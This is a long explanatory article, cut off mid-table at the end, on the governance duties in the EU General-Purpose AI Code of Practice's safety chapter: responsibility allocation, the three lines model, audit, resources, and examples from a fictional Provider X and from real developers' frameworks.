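# Organisational obligations in the safety and security chapter of the EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice

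## What the Code is and what it asks of a company

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a set of commitments that developers of AI models can sign to show that they meet the European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689. The European Commission published it on 10 July 2025. A general-purpose model, such as the large language model behind a chatbot, can perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and other companies can build it into their products. The Code's transparency and copyright chapters are for every provider, meaning every company that develops such a model and places it on the EU market. The third chapter, on safety and security, is only for the few providers whose models carry systemic risk. Systemic risks are large-scale risks specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, such as help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, or people losing control of a model.

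Much of the safety chapter deals with testing, but it also covers how a signatory (here, a provider that has signed the safety chapter) runs itself. A signatory must decide who is responsible for systemic risk, fund that work, maintain a culture in which staff can challenge decisions, protect its models from theft, and report serious incidents, such as a death or serious harm to health. Its reports go to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these providers.

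### The duties in the AI Act

The legal duties themselves are in Article 55 of the Act, and they are brief. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that works on risks from AI, hosts the texts of the Act and the Code online. According to the wording in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, a provider of a model with systemic risk must:

- evaluate the model by standardised methods that reflect the state of the art, including adversarial testing, in which testers attack the model to find its weaknesses;
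- assess and mitigate systemic risks at Union level that may come from developing the model, placing it on the market or using it;
- track, document and report serious incidents, and possible corrective measures, without undue delay;
- ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure.

That list does not include boards, budgets or company culture, which is relevant to a complaint that Meta and others have made about the Code.

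Whether a model falls under Article 55 depends on its capabilities. Because those are hard to measure, the Act uses computing power as a proxy and presumes systemic risk when training a model took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (individual additions and multiplications). A provider can contest the presumption. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who drafted the Code's safety chapter wrote that they had assumed only about 5 to 15 providers would have these duties. The threshold covered a handful of models when the Act passed, but estimates suggested that hundreds would exceed it within a few years. The experts urged the Commission to update the threshold, give providers a quick way to contest the presumption, or consider measures other than computing power. The threshold may therefore come to cover companies other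 than the large frontier developers the drafters had in mind.

### How the Code came about

Thirteen independent experts drew up the Code, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). Nine of them wrote the safety chapter: three Chairs (Matthias Samwald, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the former member of the European Parliament Marietje Schaake) and six Vice-Chairs (Samwald, Bengio et al., *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, 2025). The Commission appointed the experts, who worked through several drafts over nine months with comments from providers, civil society and other experts. Deloitte (2025) counts more than 1,400 stakeholders.

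The Commission had planned to release the Code on 2 May 2025 (Jackson, 2025, *Europe's General-Purpose AI Rulebook*), but it was finished late, which Deloitte attributes to substantive disagreements between stakeholders. The number of commitments for providers of models with systemic risk fell from 16 in the third draft to ten in the final chapter. On 1 August 2025, the day before the Act's duties for these providers began to apply, the Commission confirmed the Code as an official compliance tool (Bertuzzi, 2025, *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*).

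### The ten commitments

| No. | What a signatory commits to do | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Adopt a Safety and Security Framework, a document on how it assesses and reduces systemic risk across its models | Evidence |
| 2 | Identify the systemic risks that stem from a model | Model |
| 3 | Analyse each of those risks, by model evaluations among other means | Model |
| 4 | Decide whether the risks are acceptable, and go ahead only if they are | Model |
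| 5 | Build in safety mitigations, such as filters or training the model to refuse certain requests | Model |
| 6 | Protect the model and its infrastructure against theft, unauthorised access and unauthorised release | Organisation |
| 7 | Give the AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report on the model and keep it up to date | Evidence |
| 8 | Assign responsibility for systemic risk, provide resources for it and promote a healthy risk culture | Organisation |
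| 9 | Track, document and report serious incidents | Organisation |
| 10 | Keep records of how it carries out the chapter, and publish summaries where necessary | Evidence |

Commitments 6 and 9 follow closely from Article 55, which already requires cybersecurity and incident reporting. Article 55 has no equivalent requirement for Commitment 8, but other commitments depend on it. Commitment 4, for example, forbids a signatory from proceeding with a model unless it has found the model's risks acceptable. Whether a company follows that rule as a launch date approaches depends on who makes the decision, whether that person is also responsible for sales, and whether anyone who has seen the assessment results can reach the board.

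The AI Office learns about all of this through the Framework, the Model Report and the records. Writing, approving and updating them is organisational work too.

### What signing gives

Article 55(2) of the Act allows a provider to rely on a code of practice to demonstrate that it meets the four duties until a harmonised standard is available. A harmonised standard is a technical standard that a European standards body adopts at the Commission's request. A provider that complies with one receives a "presumption of conformity", meaning that the law presumes it meets the duties to the extent that the standard covers them. Article 55(2) does not extend this presumption to codes.

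Commentators have often blurred the two. In one encyclopaedia article, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, regulators "will assume" that a provider following the Code meets the corresponding legal requirements. That is too strong, and the EU's legislators have since removed most of the room for doubt. In July 2026 they amended the Act by a regulation known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Recital 41, in the text of the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), describes codes of practice as having "limited legal effect" and adds that they "do not grant a presumption of conformity". A recital explains a law and does not create rules of its own, but this one agrees with the plain wording of Article 55(2). (It cites Article 54(2) as the basis for relying on codes, apparently a slip for 55(2).)

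Signing does give a company a different starting point with its supervisor, the AI Office. Provider X, a fictional company, has 3,000 staff and a yearly turnover of €10 billion. It trains general-purpose models above the 10^25 threshold and sells access to them across the EU. If X does not sign, it still has to meet the four duties. It has to report its measures to the AI Office and explain why they are enough. The European Commission's *General FAQ* suggests doing this with a gap analysis, which compares the company's own measures with those in the Code. X may also receive more requests for information and for access to its models, because the AI Office will know less about what it does.

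If X signs, the Commission has undertaken to focus its enforcement on whether X adheres to the Code, so X and the AI Office would at least be arguing from the same document. The AI Office also promised to assume good faith and help companies that are still catching up after signing, without necessarily treating a gap as a broken commitment. Bertuzzi reported an expectation of smaller fines as well. But signing does not give X immunity. If X followed every measure and the Commission still found its security inadequate under Article 55(1)(d), X would have a strong argument but no presumption of compliance. Conversely, a lapse from the Code does not seem to be a breach of the Act in itself, but the signatory would lose its easiest way to prove compliance.

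The Code is easy to sign and to leave. A senior executive signs a form and emails it, and there is no deadline. A provider may leave out a chapter, but then loses the benefits of signing for that chapter. It may also withdraw at any time. If the AI Office updates the text, signatories can decide whether to sign the new version.

The chapter also contains its own presumption, which is easy to confuse with the one in the Act. Under Measure 8.1, on responsibilities, a signatory that follows a listed arrangement is presumed to fulfil that measure. This presumption applies only to the Code and does not determine whether the company meets Article 55 of the Act.

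### "Appropriate" and "state of the art"

The chapter qualifies most of its duties with flexible terms. The glossary, in the Future of Life Institute's copy, defines "appropriate" as "suitable and necessary" for assessing or mitigating systemic risk, whether through best practice, the state of the art or still more innovative methods. "Best practice" means the methods that providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk accept as the best at a given time. The "state of the art" is the forefront of "relevant research, governance, and technology" and goes beyond best practice.

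The chapter's first recital narrows a company's choice among these levels. The definition of "appropriate" alone would allow any of them as long as the measure does its job, but in the recital signatories recognise that appropriate measures will often require at least the state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. This is hard to do for a frontier model, so in the cases that matter most, "appropriate" comes close to meaning "at least state of the art". A compliance officer who reads only the measures could miss this.

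Both terms also shift with time, because they refer to what others are doing. A security set-up that was state of the art in 2025 may fall short in 2027 even if the Code has not changed. With perhaps 5 to 15 providers in the field, a single company that improves its methods can move the forefront for the rest, and "best practice" can stay low if the industry is complacent. The definition also includes "governance", which extends the standard beyond model evaluations to such things as board structures. The forefront is harder to identify there, because nobody publishes rankings of risk committees.

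The Code occasionally gives a number. Evaluation teams must have time appropriate to the risk and the method, and Appendix 3.4 gives at least 20 business days as appropriate for most cases. If Provider X allowed its biology evaluators eight days, it would need a reason, for instance that they were rerunning an established test on a slightly altered model. The Code gives no such figure for the staff and money behind systemic risk management in general. X has to decide the level itself and be able to defend it, because Measure 10.1 requires signatories to keep track of their key decisions and their justifications for relying on a particular best practice or state-of-the-art method, in case the AI Office asks for them.

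### Smaller companies

The chapter has lighter rules for small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) and for small mid-caps (SMCs), companies that have recently outgrown the SME category. The Commission defines an SME as a company with fewer than 250 staff and either a turnover of at most €50 million or a balance sheet of at most €43 million. An SMC has fewer than 750 staff, with corresponding ceilings of €150 million and €129 million. These signatories may write less detailed Model Reports, to the extent that their size makes this necessary. They can ask the AI Office for support with external evaluations and with monitoring a model after release. Under Measure 8.1, they may give oversight of systemic risk mainly to one member of the supervisory board, whereas a large company would need a committee or another suitable body to benefit from the presumption of fulfilment.

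The Code gives no comparable relief on security or incident reporting, presumably because a stolen model can do the same damage whatever the size of the company that lost it. Few companies that train at this scale will be small enough to qualify for any relief, though a young start-up with little revenue might. Provider X is far too large to qualify.

### Who has signed

Kroet (2025) counted some 26 companies among the first signatories on 1 August 2025. By September 2026, the list in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* had 21 names and a separate entry for xAI. It includes Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, along with smaller developers such as Aleph Alpha, Black Forest Labs and Cohere. Accexible, which came first on an earlier version of the list, is no longer there. Many of the 21 are unlikely to have a model above the threshold.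 Such a provider can still sign the safety chapter and specify which of its models to cover, but the list does not show which companies have done so.

xAI signed only the Code's safety and security chapter, so it has to show by other means that it meets the AI Act's transparency and copyright duties.

Meta is the most prominent company to refuse to sign the Code. Its Chief Global Affairs Officer, Joel Kaplan, announced the decision on 18 July 2025, as Euronews (2025) reported. He said the Code creates "legal uncertainties" for developers and contains measures that go "far beyond the scope of the AI Act". Article 55 still applies to Meta if it has a model with systemic risk on the EU market, and Jackson gives its Llama models as an example of the kind that the safety chapter addresses. The Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek are also absent from the Commission's list.

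### The timetable, and what the 2026 Omnibus changed

The duties on providers have applied since 2 August 2025. The Commission's enforcement, which includes requests for information, access to models and recalls, began on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. Providers of models released before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to bring them into compliance. If Provider X released one model in the spring of 2025 and another that autumn, it has until August 2027 to bring the first into compliance, but the second had to comply from its release, even though the Commission could not yet fine X for a failure.

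The Digital Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before enforcement began. It postponed the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, but did not change Articles 51 to 55 or the provisions that set the dates for general-purpose models. In the consolidated text in *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, the chapter on general-purpose models still applies from 2 August 2025, except for Article 101, on fines, which applies from the Act's general application date of 2 August 2026.

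The Omnibus did change the standing of codes. Under the old Article 56(6), the Commission could approve a code by an implementing act and give it "general validity" within the Union. Removing that power closed one route by which the Code could have become more than a voluntary tool. The Commission now assesses whether a code is adequate, taking utmost account of the opinion of the AI Board, in which the member states sit, and publishes the result. The Omnibus also added definitions of SME and SMC to the Act. It made the AI Office the sole supervisor of most AI systems that a provider builds on its own model, so Provider X will usually answer to the same officials for its chatbot as for the underlying model.

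### The main objections

Kaplan's charge of overreach has some merit, since the drafters mention risk committees and anonymous staff surveys and Article 55 does not. But the glossary counts Commitments 1 and 7 to 10 as "governance mitigations", and so as part of the systemic risk mitigation that Article 55(1)(b) requires. A court might one day have to decide whether a healthy risk culture mitigates risk. The drafters' reading is plausible, because careful testing of a model does little to mitigate risk if the company lets its head of product overrule the result. The drafters also acknowledged "challenging legal constraints" on what they could do, named whistleblower protection as a gap in the law, and asked the AI Office to open a reporting channel for it.

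The other reply to the charge is that nobody has to sign, which is true. Bertuzzi reported that the US administration has accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign, but that accusation overstates the matter. Even so, the Code still affects companies that don't sign. A non-signatory that takes up the suggested gap analysis measures itself against the Code anyway and can expect more questions afterwards. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggests that the chapter may shape expectations of frontier developers worldwide.

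The drafters defend the Code's burden on companies as proportionate. A signatory need not repeat assessments that still hold, may cover several models in one report if they cannot be understood separately, and can skip some steps for a model that is no riskier than one already assessed. This defence is good for the 5 to 15 developers the drafters had in mind, but it weakens as more companies cross the threshold of 10^25 operations, which the Omnibus did not change.

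The critics have the stronger case on vagueness. The drafters had dropped performance indicators by the third draft, and much of what remains depends on the word "appropriate". They argue that methods for making these models safe are still developing, so signatories should interpret the text by its purpose. The Commission adds that the AI Office can issue guidance and will review the Code at least every two years. A Signatory Taskforce, chaired by the Office, works towards coherent application of the Code. This may help in time. For Provider X, the uncertainty is greatest in the organisational duties, where it cannot use a test score to show compliance. Measure 8.1 is the only place in the chapter where the drafters described an arrangement and agreed in advance that it is sufficient if it suits the risks.

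## Assigning responsibility for systemic risk

Measure 8.1 requires every signatory to define clearly, at all levels of the organisation, who is responsible for managing the systemic risks of its models. Signatories can do this in several ways, but those that adopt the arrangement described in the Code are presumed to have fulfilled the measure.

### Four responsibilities, five levels

In the Future of Life Institute's copy of the chapter, a signatory has to assign at least four responsibilities:

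- oversight, which means overseeing the company's processes for assessing and mitigating systemic risk;
- ownership, which means managing the risks, running those processes and managing the response to serious incidents;
- monitoring, which means supporting the people who run the processes and checking on them;
- assurance, which means giving the supervisory body independent grounds to believe that the processes are adequate.

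The four responsibilities are a minimum. The measure introduces them with "includes", which the glossary defines as introducing a non-exhaustive list.

Monitoring and assurance both involve checking other people's work. The executive in charge of monitoring works with the business teams from week to week, helping and challenging them. Whoever provides assurance takes no part in that work and tells the supervisory body whether all of it, including the monitoring, is adequate.

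The signatory then divides these responsibilities across five levels: the supervisory part of the management body (or a separate independent council in its place), the executive part, the operational teams, internal assurance providers such as an audit team, and external ones such as third-party auditors. Executives share ownership of systemic risks with the operational teams below them, and assurance can come from inside or outside the company.

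The management body is the organ that national law empowers to run a company and oversee its executives. Large German companies split these functions between an executive board and a supervisory board. Elsewhere a single board often performs both, with non-executive directors doing most of the overseeing. The glossary's definition covers either structure, but it fits less well where the head of research is a senior employee without a board seat, as is common in American companies. However, the measure gives "Head of Research" as an example of an executive member of the management body, so the drafters probably meant the top executives, whatever their formal status.

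The list includes internal and external assurance providers only "if available", so a signatory does not breach the general duty merely by lacking an internal audit team. It still has to make somebody responsible for assurance.

### The arrangement that earns the presumption

| Responsibility | Who holds it in the Code's arrangement | Who holds it at Provider X |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | A committee of the management body in its supervisory function, such as a risk or audit committee, or one or more suitable independent bodies | The risk committee of the supervisory board |
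| Ownership | Executives who also run the activities that can produce systemic risk, with lower-level duties for operational managers | The head of research, with a manager for each risk |
| Monitoring | At least one executive who does not run those activities | The chief risk officer |
| Assurance | A relevant party such as a head of internal audit, with the support of an internal audit function or equivalent, and external assurance as appropriate | The head of internal audit |

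A signatory has to adopt all four rows to benefit from the presumption. One that has a risk committee, a responsible head of research and a chief risk officer, but nobody to provide assurance, must justify its whole allocation. The arrangement must also be "appropriate for the systemic risks" of the company's models. A chief risk officer with one assistant may be enough for a developer just above the computing threshold, but would put the presumption in doubt at a company whose next model may help people make biological weapons.

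Measure 8.1 does not specify who decides on a release. Commitment 4 requires a company to find the risks acceptable before it goes ahead, but the Code does not assign that decision to anyone, and Measure 8.1 does not give the chief risk officer a veto. Two signatories could therefore both qualify for the presumption of compliance even if the chief risk officer can stop a launch at one and can only advise at the other.

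### The separation rule

The executive who monitors systemic risk "must not also be responsible" for the core business activities that may produce it, such as research and product development. This separation avoids a conflict of interest. For example, a head of research who has promised a model by October has a strong incentive to read an ambiguous test result as harmless, and may do so without noticing.

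The executives who own systemic risks must also run research or product. This is meant to keep the people who build the models responsible for the risks, while someone who is not responsible for a launch checks on them. If the chief risk officer owned the risks instead, the head of research could treat safety as another department's problem.

The separation rule covers only what the monitoring executive is responsible for, not whom that executive reports to, who sets the pay or who can end the contract. A chief risk officer whose bonus depends on launch revenue would therefore comply with its wording. Even with the rule in place, the chief executive is usually the boss of both the head of research and the chief risk officer, which is why assurance has to go directly to the supervisory body. The rule does not apply to small and medium-sized companies and small mid-caps, where one executive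 with the task of monitoring is enough. In those companies the supervisory body can also provide the assurance itself by periodically assessing the company's processes, for example when it approves the assessment of the Framework.

### What a company with another arrangement has to show

A company that organises itself differently is not in breach, but it cannot rely on the presumption. It must show that it has assigned all four responsibilities and that the way it spread them suits its governance structure and complexity.

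A signatory without a chief risk officer might give monitoring to a safety council of senior staff and outside experts, with some of the staff also working on products. The company would have to explain why those members can still judge a launch impartially, what the council sees and when, and what happens if it objects. In the chapter's sixth recital, signatories recognise that alternative means deserve recognition as advances in the state of the art if they demonstrably achieve equal or better safety outcomes more efficiently. This is of limited help to the company because no test measures the outcome of a reporting line. The best evidence would probably be the company's own record of decisions, especially cases where the council objected and the company changed its plans.

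*EU AI Act* (2025), by the law firm Latham & Watkins, warns that the Code's guidelines on compliance and audit structures may conflict with companies' existing processes and ideas of responsibility. This is a fair criticism of the arrangement, but it is a weaker objection to the measure itself because a signatory can keep its own structure if it explains it.

### The three lines model

The arrangement closely resembles the "three lines" model, a standard way of dividing up risk management that is most common in banking. In the Institute of Internal Auditors' version, the first line is the people who provide products and services, and they manage the risks of their own work. The second line is specialists in risk and compliance, who support and challenge the first. The third line is internal audit, which is independent of management and reports to the board. These lines correspond to ownership,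 monitoring and assurance in the Code, where the board has oversight.

Jonas Schuett's *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022), published two and a half years before the Code, describes how AI companies could apply the three lines model. The chief technology officer or chief scientific officer would carry ultimate responsibility in the first line, a chief risk officer would lead the second, and a chief audit executive would lead the third. Measure 8.1 does not mention the three lines, but its examples of who could hold each responsibility are much the same, and both texts describe a "cascading responsibility structure" below the executives.

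In Schuett's version, the first line identifies risks and estimates how likely and severe they are, with help from the second, whereas the Code lists "conducting risk assessments" under monitoring. The Code's arrangement moves the assessment further from the people who want to launch, but the chief risk officer then partly monitors their own team's work, which makes internal audit more important.

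The origins of the three lines of defence model are unclear. Schuett mentions theories that it came from the military, sport or quality control. The Basel Committee, which sets standards for bank supervisors, suggested something similar in 1999, and the first explicit mention was probably in 2003. Regulators began to recommend the model after the financial crisis of 2007–2008. In a 2015 survey of internal audit professionals in 166 countries, 75% said their organisation followed it. In a 2021 survey of chief audit executives in Austria, Germany and Switzerland, the figure was 88%.

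### The case for and against it in AI companies

Schuett argues that the model has three benefits. Allocating responsibility systematically exposes risks that nobody manages because two teams each assume the other does. Auditors find practices that look good on paper but do not work. The board gets information that does not come from the executives it is supposed to oversee.

Non-executive directors work part-time and learn most of what they know about the company from its managers, who may tell the directors what they want to hear. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) describes internal audit as the board's "eyes and ears" and distinguishes it from the chief risk officer, who tells the board how large the risks are. The head of internal audit tells the board how far to trust that report, for instance whether its method is flawed.

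Critics of the model can draw on two decades of bank failures. Arndorfer and Minto, as summarised by Schuett, found that first-line staff had incentives to put profit before risk, that second-line staff were too close to the profit-makers and often lacked the skill to challenge them, and that the quality of internal audit depended on the individual auditors. Others object that several layers of control give a false sense of security, because each layer relies on the next. The second line may also see only what the first line chooses to show it. All of these problems could be worse at an AI developer, where the people best able to spot a flawed evaluation are often those who designed it.

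Schuett accepts much of this criticism but replies that it concerns how companies implement the model. That may be right, but it makes the model hard to test, since any failure can be blamed on poor implementation. Schuett found no high-quality study of whether the three lines reduce risk to an acceptable level. There is some evidence on internal audit alone, from a survey of chief audit executives at 37 German multinationals. Managers of audited business units perceived a greater decline in risk than managers of unaudited units, but the sample was small and the survey measured only perceptions. Banks also differ from AI developers, which are research organisations whose worst failures would mostly hurt people outside the company.

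The case for Measure 8.1 therefore rests mainly on plausibility. It seems good to me in outline, because someone has to own the risk and the people who own it should not be the only ones to report on it. But the evidence is thin, which is a reason to make the arrangement a safe option rather than a requirement, as the drafters did.

### Provider X, role by role

Provider X has an executive board and a supervisory board. The supervisory board's risk committee consists of three of its members, who have no other role at X. The committee is responsible for oversight and meets every month and before each major release.

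X's head of research sits on the executive board and owns the systemic risks of every model. Under the head of research, one manager is responsible for biological and chemical risks, one for cyberattacks, one for manipulation and one for loss of control. The head of product runs some safeguards, such as checking who opens an account. The Code would allow X to divide ownership between the two executives, but Schuett advises against splitting ultimate responsibility because that can dilute it. The head of research therefore remains responsible for each risk as a whole.

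The chief risk officer also sits on the executive board and has no research or product duties. This officer's team assesses the risks, using test results from the research department and running its own checks. X's safety researchers stay in the research department. Schuett, who would arguably avoid giving such teams the second-line role, notes that they rarely see themselves as responsible for risk management.

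X adds its own rule that both the head of research and the chief risk officer must sign off on a release. If they disagree, the risk committee decides. The chief executive can argue before the committee but cannot alone overrule the chief risk officer.

The head of internal audit reports to the risk committee, which approves the audit plan, sets the head's pay and alone can dismiss them. For the plan, X can draw on *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025), which was written with Commitment 8 in mind. The paper distinguishes audits of the model (whether the dangerous-capability tests measure what they should), of the systems around it (whether anyone would notice a break-in) and of governance (whether the right people took the decision with the right information). Governance audits are the cheapest and stay valid longest, but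 they can become disconnected from the technology. The paper gives the example of Equifax, a credit bureau that had risk registers and incident policies but had left known vulnerabilities unpatched when it suffered a huge data breach in 2017.

High-risk areas normally get a yearly audit, but Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models appear roughly every 110 days, so a yearly audit would happen only once every three releases or so. X audits its governance and security systems yearly and its model evaluations twice a year. It also keeps staff free for rapid reviews, which take six to eight weeks and give more limited assurance.

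X also has to choose who does the auditing. An outside firm looks more independent, but it would need access to X's most sensitive material and would know little about how X works. Employees know the company, but outsiders may doubt their independence. X follows the mixed approach that Gomez and colleagues favour, in which an internal head of audit brings in specialists. It hires outside biologists to review its biology tests and bars its own auditors from reviewing controls that they recently helped to design.

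### A faulty version

If X has no chief risk officer and gives monitoring to a head of safety who reports to the head of research, its company chart still lists four people for the four responsibilities.

Three weeks before a launch, a biology evaluation gives a borderline result. The head of safety wants another 20 business days of testing. The head of research, who has promised the chief executive the launch date, says the result is good enough, and the disagreement goes no further. The risk committee receives a paper, approved by the head of research, that describes the risk as acceptable.

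X has lost the presumption because its head of safety is not an executive on the management body, but the practical losses are larger. The risk committee no longer hears about disagreements between two executives of equal rank, which is the most useful signal it could get. The head of safety's promotion and budget depend on the person whose work is under review, so the head of safety will probably learn which objections are worth raising. Internal audit could still discover the overruled request, but perhaps only months after the release.

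Promoting the head of safety to the executive board without changing the reporting line would satisfy the Code's wording but fix little else. X would do better to have the head of safety report to the chief executive, with a right to go directly to the risk committee. The safety researchers can stay under the head of research as long as someone else does the monitoring.

### What signatories' own frameworks provide

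Anthropic and OpenAI both publish how they divide these tasks, and neither document goes through the Code's four responsibilities one by one.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides on release | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leadership, after a recommendation from the Safety Advisory Group |
| Who can object | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose approval is necessary in some cases | The board's Safety and Security Committee, which can delay a release |
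| Who audits | An internal review; a yearly outside review of procedure; outside review of some risk reports | Outside auditors for security; the public summary names no internal audit of risk management |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026, version of 8 July) is a voluntary policy on catastrophic risk. Anthropic covers legal requirements that go beyond it in separate documents, so its submissions to the AI Office may contain more. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether development or release goes ahead, then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that can elect some of the directors. The board and the Trust have to approve the risk report only if the decision depends heavily on the "marginal risk" argument that Anthropic's models add relatively little to the risk other developers' models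 already pose.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer has both ownership and monitoring duties. The officer approves releases, but also interprets the policy, oversees its implementation and receives reports of noncompliance. The policy does not bar the officer from also running research or product. If Anthropic relied on this post alone for monitoring, it would have to check whether the post meets the separation rule. When a report concerns the officer's own conduct, at least one recipient is a board member, which addresses one obvious conflict of interest.

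Anthropic promises a regular internal review but doesn't specify who conducts it. The yearly outside review covers whether the company followed its procedures, not whether the results were sound. In April 2026, Anthropic gave the Trust the power to request an outside review of a risk report and to approve the reviewers. Such a review is compulsory only when a heavily redacted report covers a "highly capable" model, which GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes as a very high bar.

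Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, an internal group of leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, leadership accepts or rejects the recommendations, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decisions. According to OpenAI's (2025) update for the Paris AI summit, the committee can delay a release until the company has resolved safety concerns. The power to stop a launch therefore sits with leadership and the committee.

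OpenAI (2026) published the other document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, on 28 May as the public summary of its Framework under the Code. It gives oversight for EU purposes to the board of OpenAI Ireland Limited, which makes legal sense because that subsidiary is the provider of the models in the EU. The arrangement works only if the Irish directors see the test results in time and can hold back a model that their parent company built and wants to sell. The document does not name the directors or describe such a power. Changes to the Framework also go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The division of roles may soon change, because OpenAI was preparing a new version of the *Preparedness Framework* in August 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

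Google and Microsoft are large listed groups, and Schuett wrote in 2022 that the big technology companies all seemed to have internal audit, but that their audit teams often neglected AI's risks to society. In Schuett's 2023 account, Google DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council dealt mostly with the company's ethics principles. Both observations predate the Code. The easiest improvement for such companies is to add systemic risk to the existing group audit plan, whereas a younger developer has to build an audit team first.

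### How the allocation goes wrong

The most common fault is likely to be a title without authority, because titles are easy to give. G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, has a framework that gives oversight of its frontier models to a board made up of its Chief Responsible AI Officer, Head of Responsible AI, Head of Technology Risk and General Counsel. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) still scored the framework at 25% for having an executive risk officer with sufficient resources, and at zero for having a committee that advises management on risk decisions. Good wording is also easy to obtain. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, offers developers a sample text with a section on allocating responsibility in its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), but warns that the text may not fully adhere to the Code.

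To judge whether the chief risk officer at Provider X has real authority, one would look at whether the officer received the biology results on the same day as the head of research, and whether any launch date moved after the officer objected. An officer who first learns of a launch from the press release does not have that authority.

A risk committee that never refuses a release is harder to judge. If X's committee has approved all twelve releases it considered, it may be a rubber stamp, or it may be so strict that nobody brings it a weak case. The minutes would help show which. A working committee sends papers back, attaches conditions and asks for tests the executives had not planned, while one that rubber-stamps decisions approves a long paper at the meeting where it first sees it.

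In 2023 Schuett found no frontier developer that seemed to have an internal audit function. Two years later Gomez and colleagues found that developers were buying security certificates and outside tests of particular models, with little sign of assurance over governance as a whole. Without that assurance, a board may know that a model passed its tests but not whether the company followed its own Framework. Hiring an auditor does not guarantee that the board will find out, since senior managers can find informal ways to influence auditors. Few people know both auditing and frontier AI, and audits slow things down. Schuett reckons that auditors might have found flaws in OpenAI's risk assessment of GPT-4 and delayed its release by weeks or months, though causing such delays when needed is part of an audit's purpose.

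A founder who holds several roles can undermine the allocation of responsibility. Suppose X's founder is chief executive, directs research and chairs the board. The chief risk officer and the oversight committee then both report to the person who owns the risks. This arrangement would still satisfy the separation rule, because the chief risk officer is a separate person. Measure 8.1 does not specify who may sit on the oversight committee, although its phrase "another suitable independent body" suggests that the drafters expected the supervisory body to be independent too.

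Formal independence may not be enough against a powerful chief executive. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, and members reportedly felt he had withheld important information from them. After protests inside and outside the company, Altman returned and several directors had to leave. Schuett does not claim that internal audit would have changed the outcome. An internal audit might at least have given the directors a record that did not depend on their own impressions of him.

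## Providing adequate resources

Measure 8.2 requires signatories to ensure that their management bodies oversee the allocation of resources to everyone who holds a responsibility under Measure 8.1. These resources must be appropriate for the systemic risks of their models and include staff, money, access to information and knowledge, and computing power.

The Code does not specify a share of turnover or a minimum headcount that providers must commit. Unlike Measure 8.1, the measure on resources does not describe an arrangement that would be presumed to fulfil it.

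Executives may set the safety and security budgets, but the management body has to oversee them, which is hard to do if it sees only one yearly total. The duty covers all four responsibilities, so internal audit needs resources too. For example, an auditor who doubts the result of a model's biology test may need computing power to rerun it. Whether resources are adequate depends on the risk, so if Provider X's next model gives much more help with cyberattacks, X has to review its resources even if its revenue has fallen. X can use its Framework to plan for this, because the Framework must estimate when X will have a model above the highest risk tier its models have reached so far, and X can start hiring cyber specialists before that date.

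### Where the Code becomes concrete

Appendix 3.4, in the Future of Life Institute's copy of the chapter, is the closest thing to a resource standard. It applies to the teams that evaluate a model during a full risk assessment, which a signatory must complete at least before placing the model on the market. It does not apply to the lighter tests that a company runs at other points.

A team must combine technical skill with knowledge of the risk. Under the appendix, signs of this include a doctorate, recognised publications or equivalent experience, the design of an established evaluation method, and three years' work in a relevant field. These are indications, not requirements, so a skilled hacker without a degree can qualify.

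Evaluators also need adequate access to the model. Where appropriate, that includes its internal activations, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. They need that version because a model trained to refuse questions about pathogens will do badly on a biology test even if it knows the answers, and an attacker may be able to remove the refusals.

The computing budget has to allow for long runs, parallel runs and reruns. Engineers have to be available to find software bugs that make a model look weaker than it is. For example, if a test program crashes halfway through a simulated cyberattack, the model gets a low score that is falsely reassuring.

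The Code gives at least 20 business days as an example of enough time for most risks and methods. This covers designing or adapting a test, debugging it, running it and analysing the results. A new kind of test may need longer. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models appear about every 110 days, or nearly 80 business days. A biology team that spends 20 business days testing each release therefore uses about a quarter of its time on final tests, not counting the time it needs to develop new ones.

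Outside evaluators must receive adequate resources on the same terms. The Model Report must describe the access and resources that both groups received. Alternatively, the signatory can have outside evaluators send the description of their own access and resources directly to the AI Office, which makes it harder to present a rushed test as a thorough one.

Commitment 9 also requires companies to provide resources for handling serious incidents, in proportion to the severity of the incident and the model's part in it. Companies can't know either in advance, and the shortest reporting deadline is two days, including weekends, so they need people on call and a way to bring in more engineers for a large incident.

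### A resource record for Provider X

X's chief risk officer compiles a one-page record for the risk committee twice a year and before each major release. The Code requires X to keep track of key decisions in its risk management, but does not prescribe this document. The figures below are invented and are not recommended levels.

| Resource | X's figure | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
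| Staff | 150 of 3,000 (5%): 90 in evaluation and safety research, 40 under the chief risk officer, 12 on incidents, 8 in internal audit | Ownership, monitoring and assurance all have people behind them | Their skills, and whether X moves them to product work before a launch |
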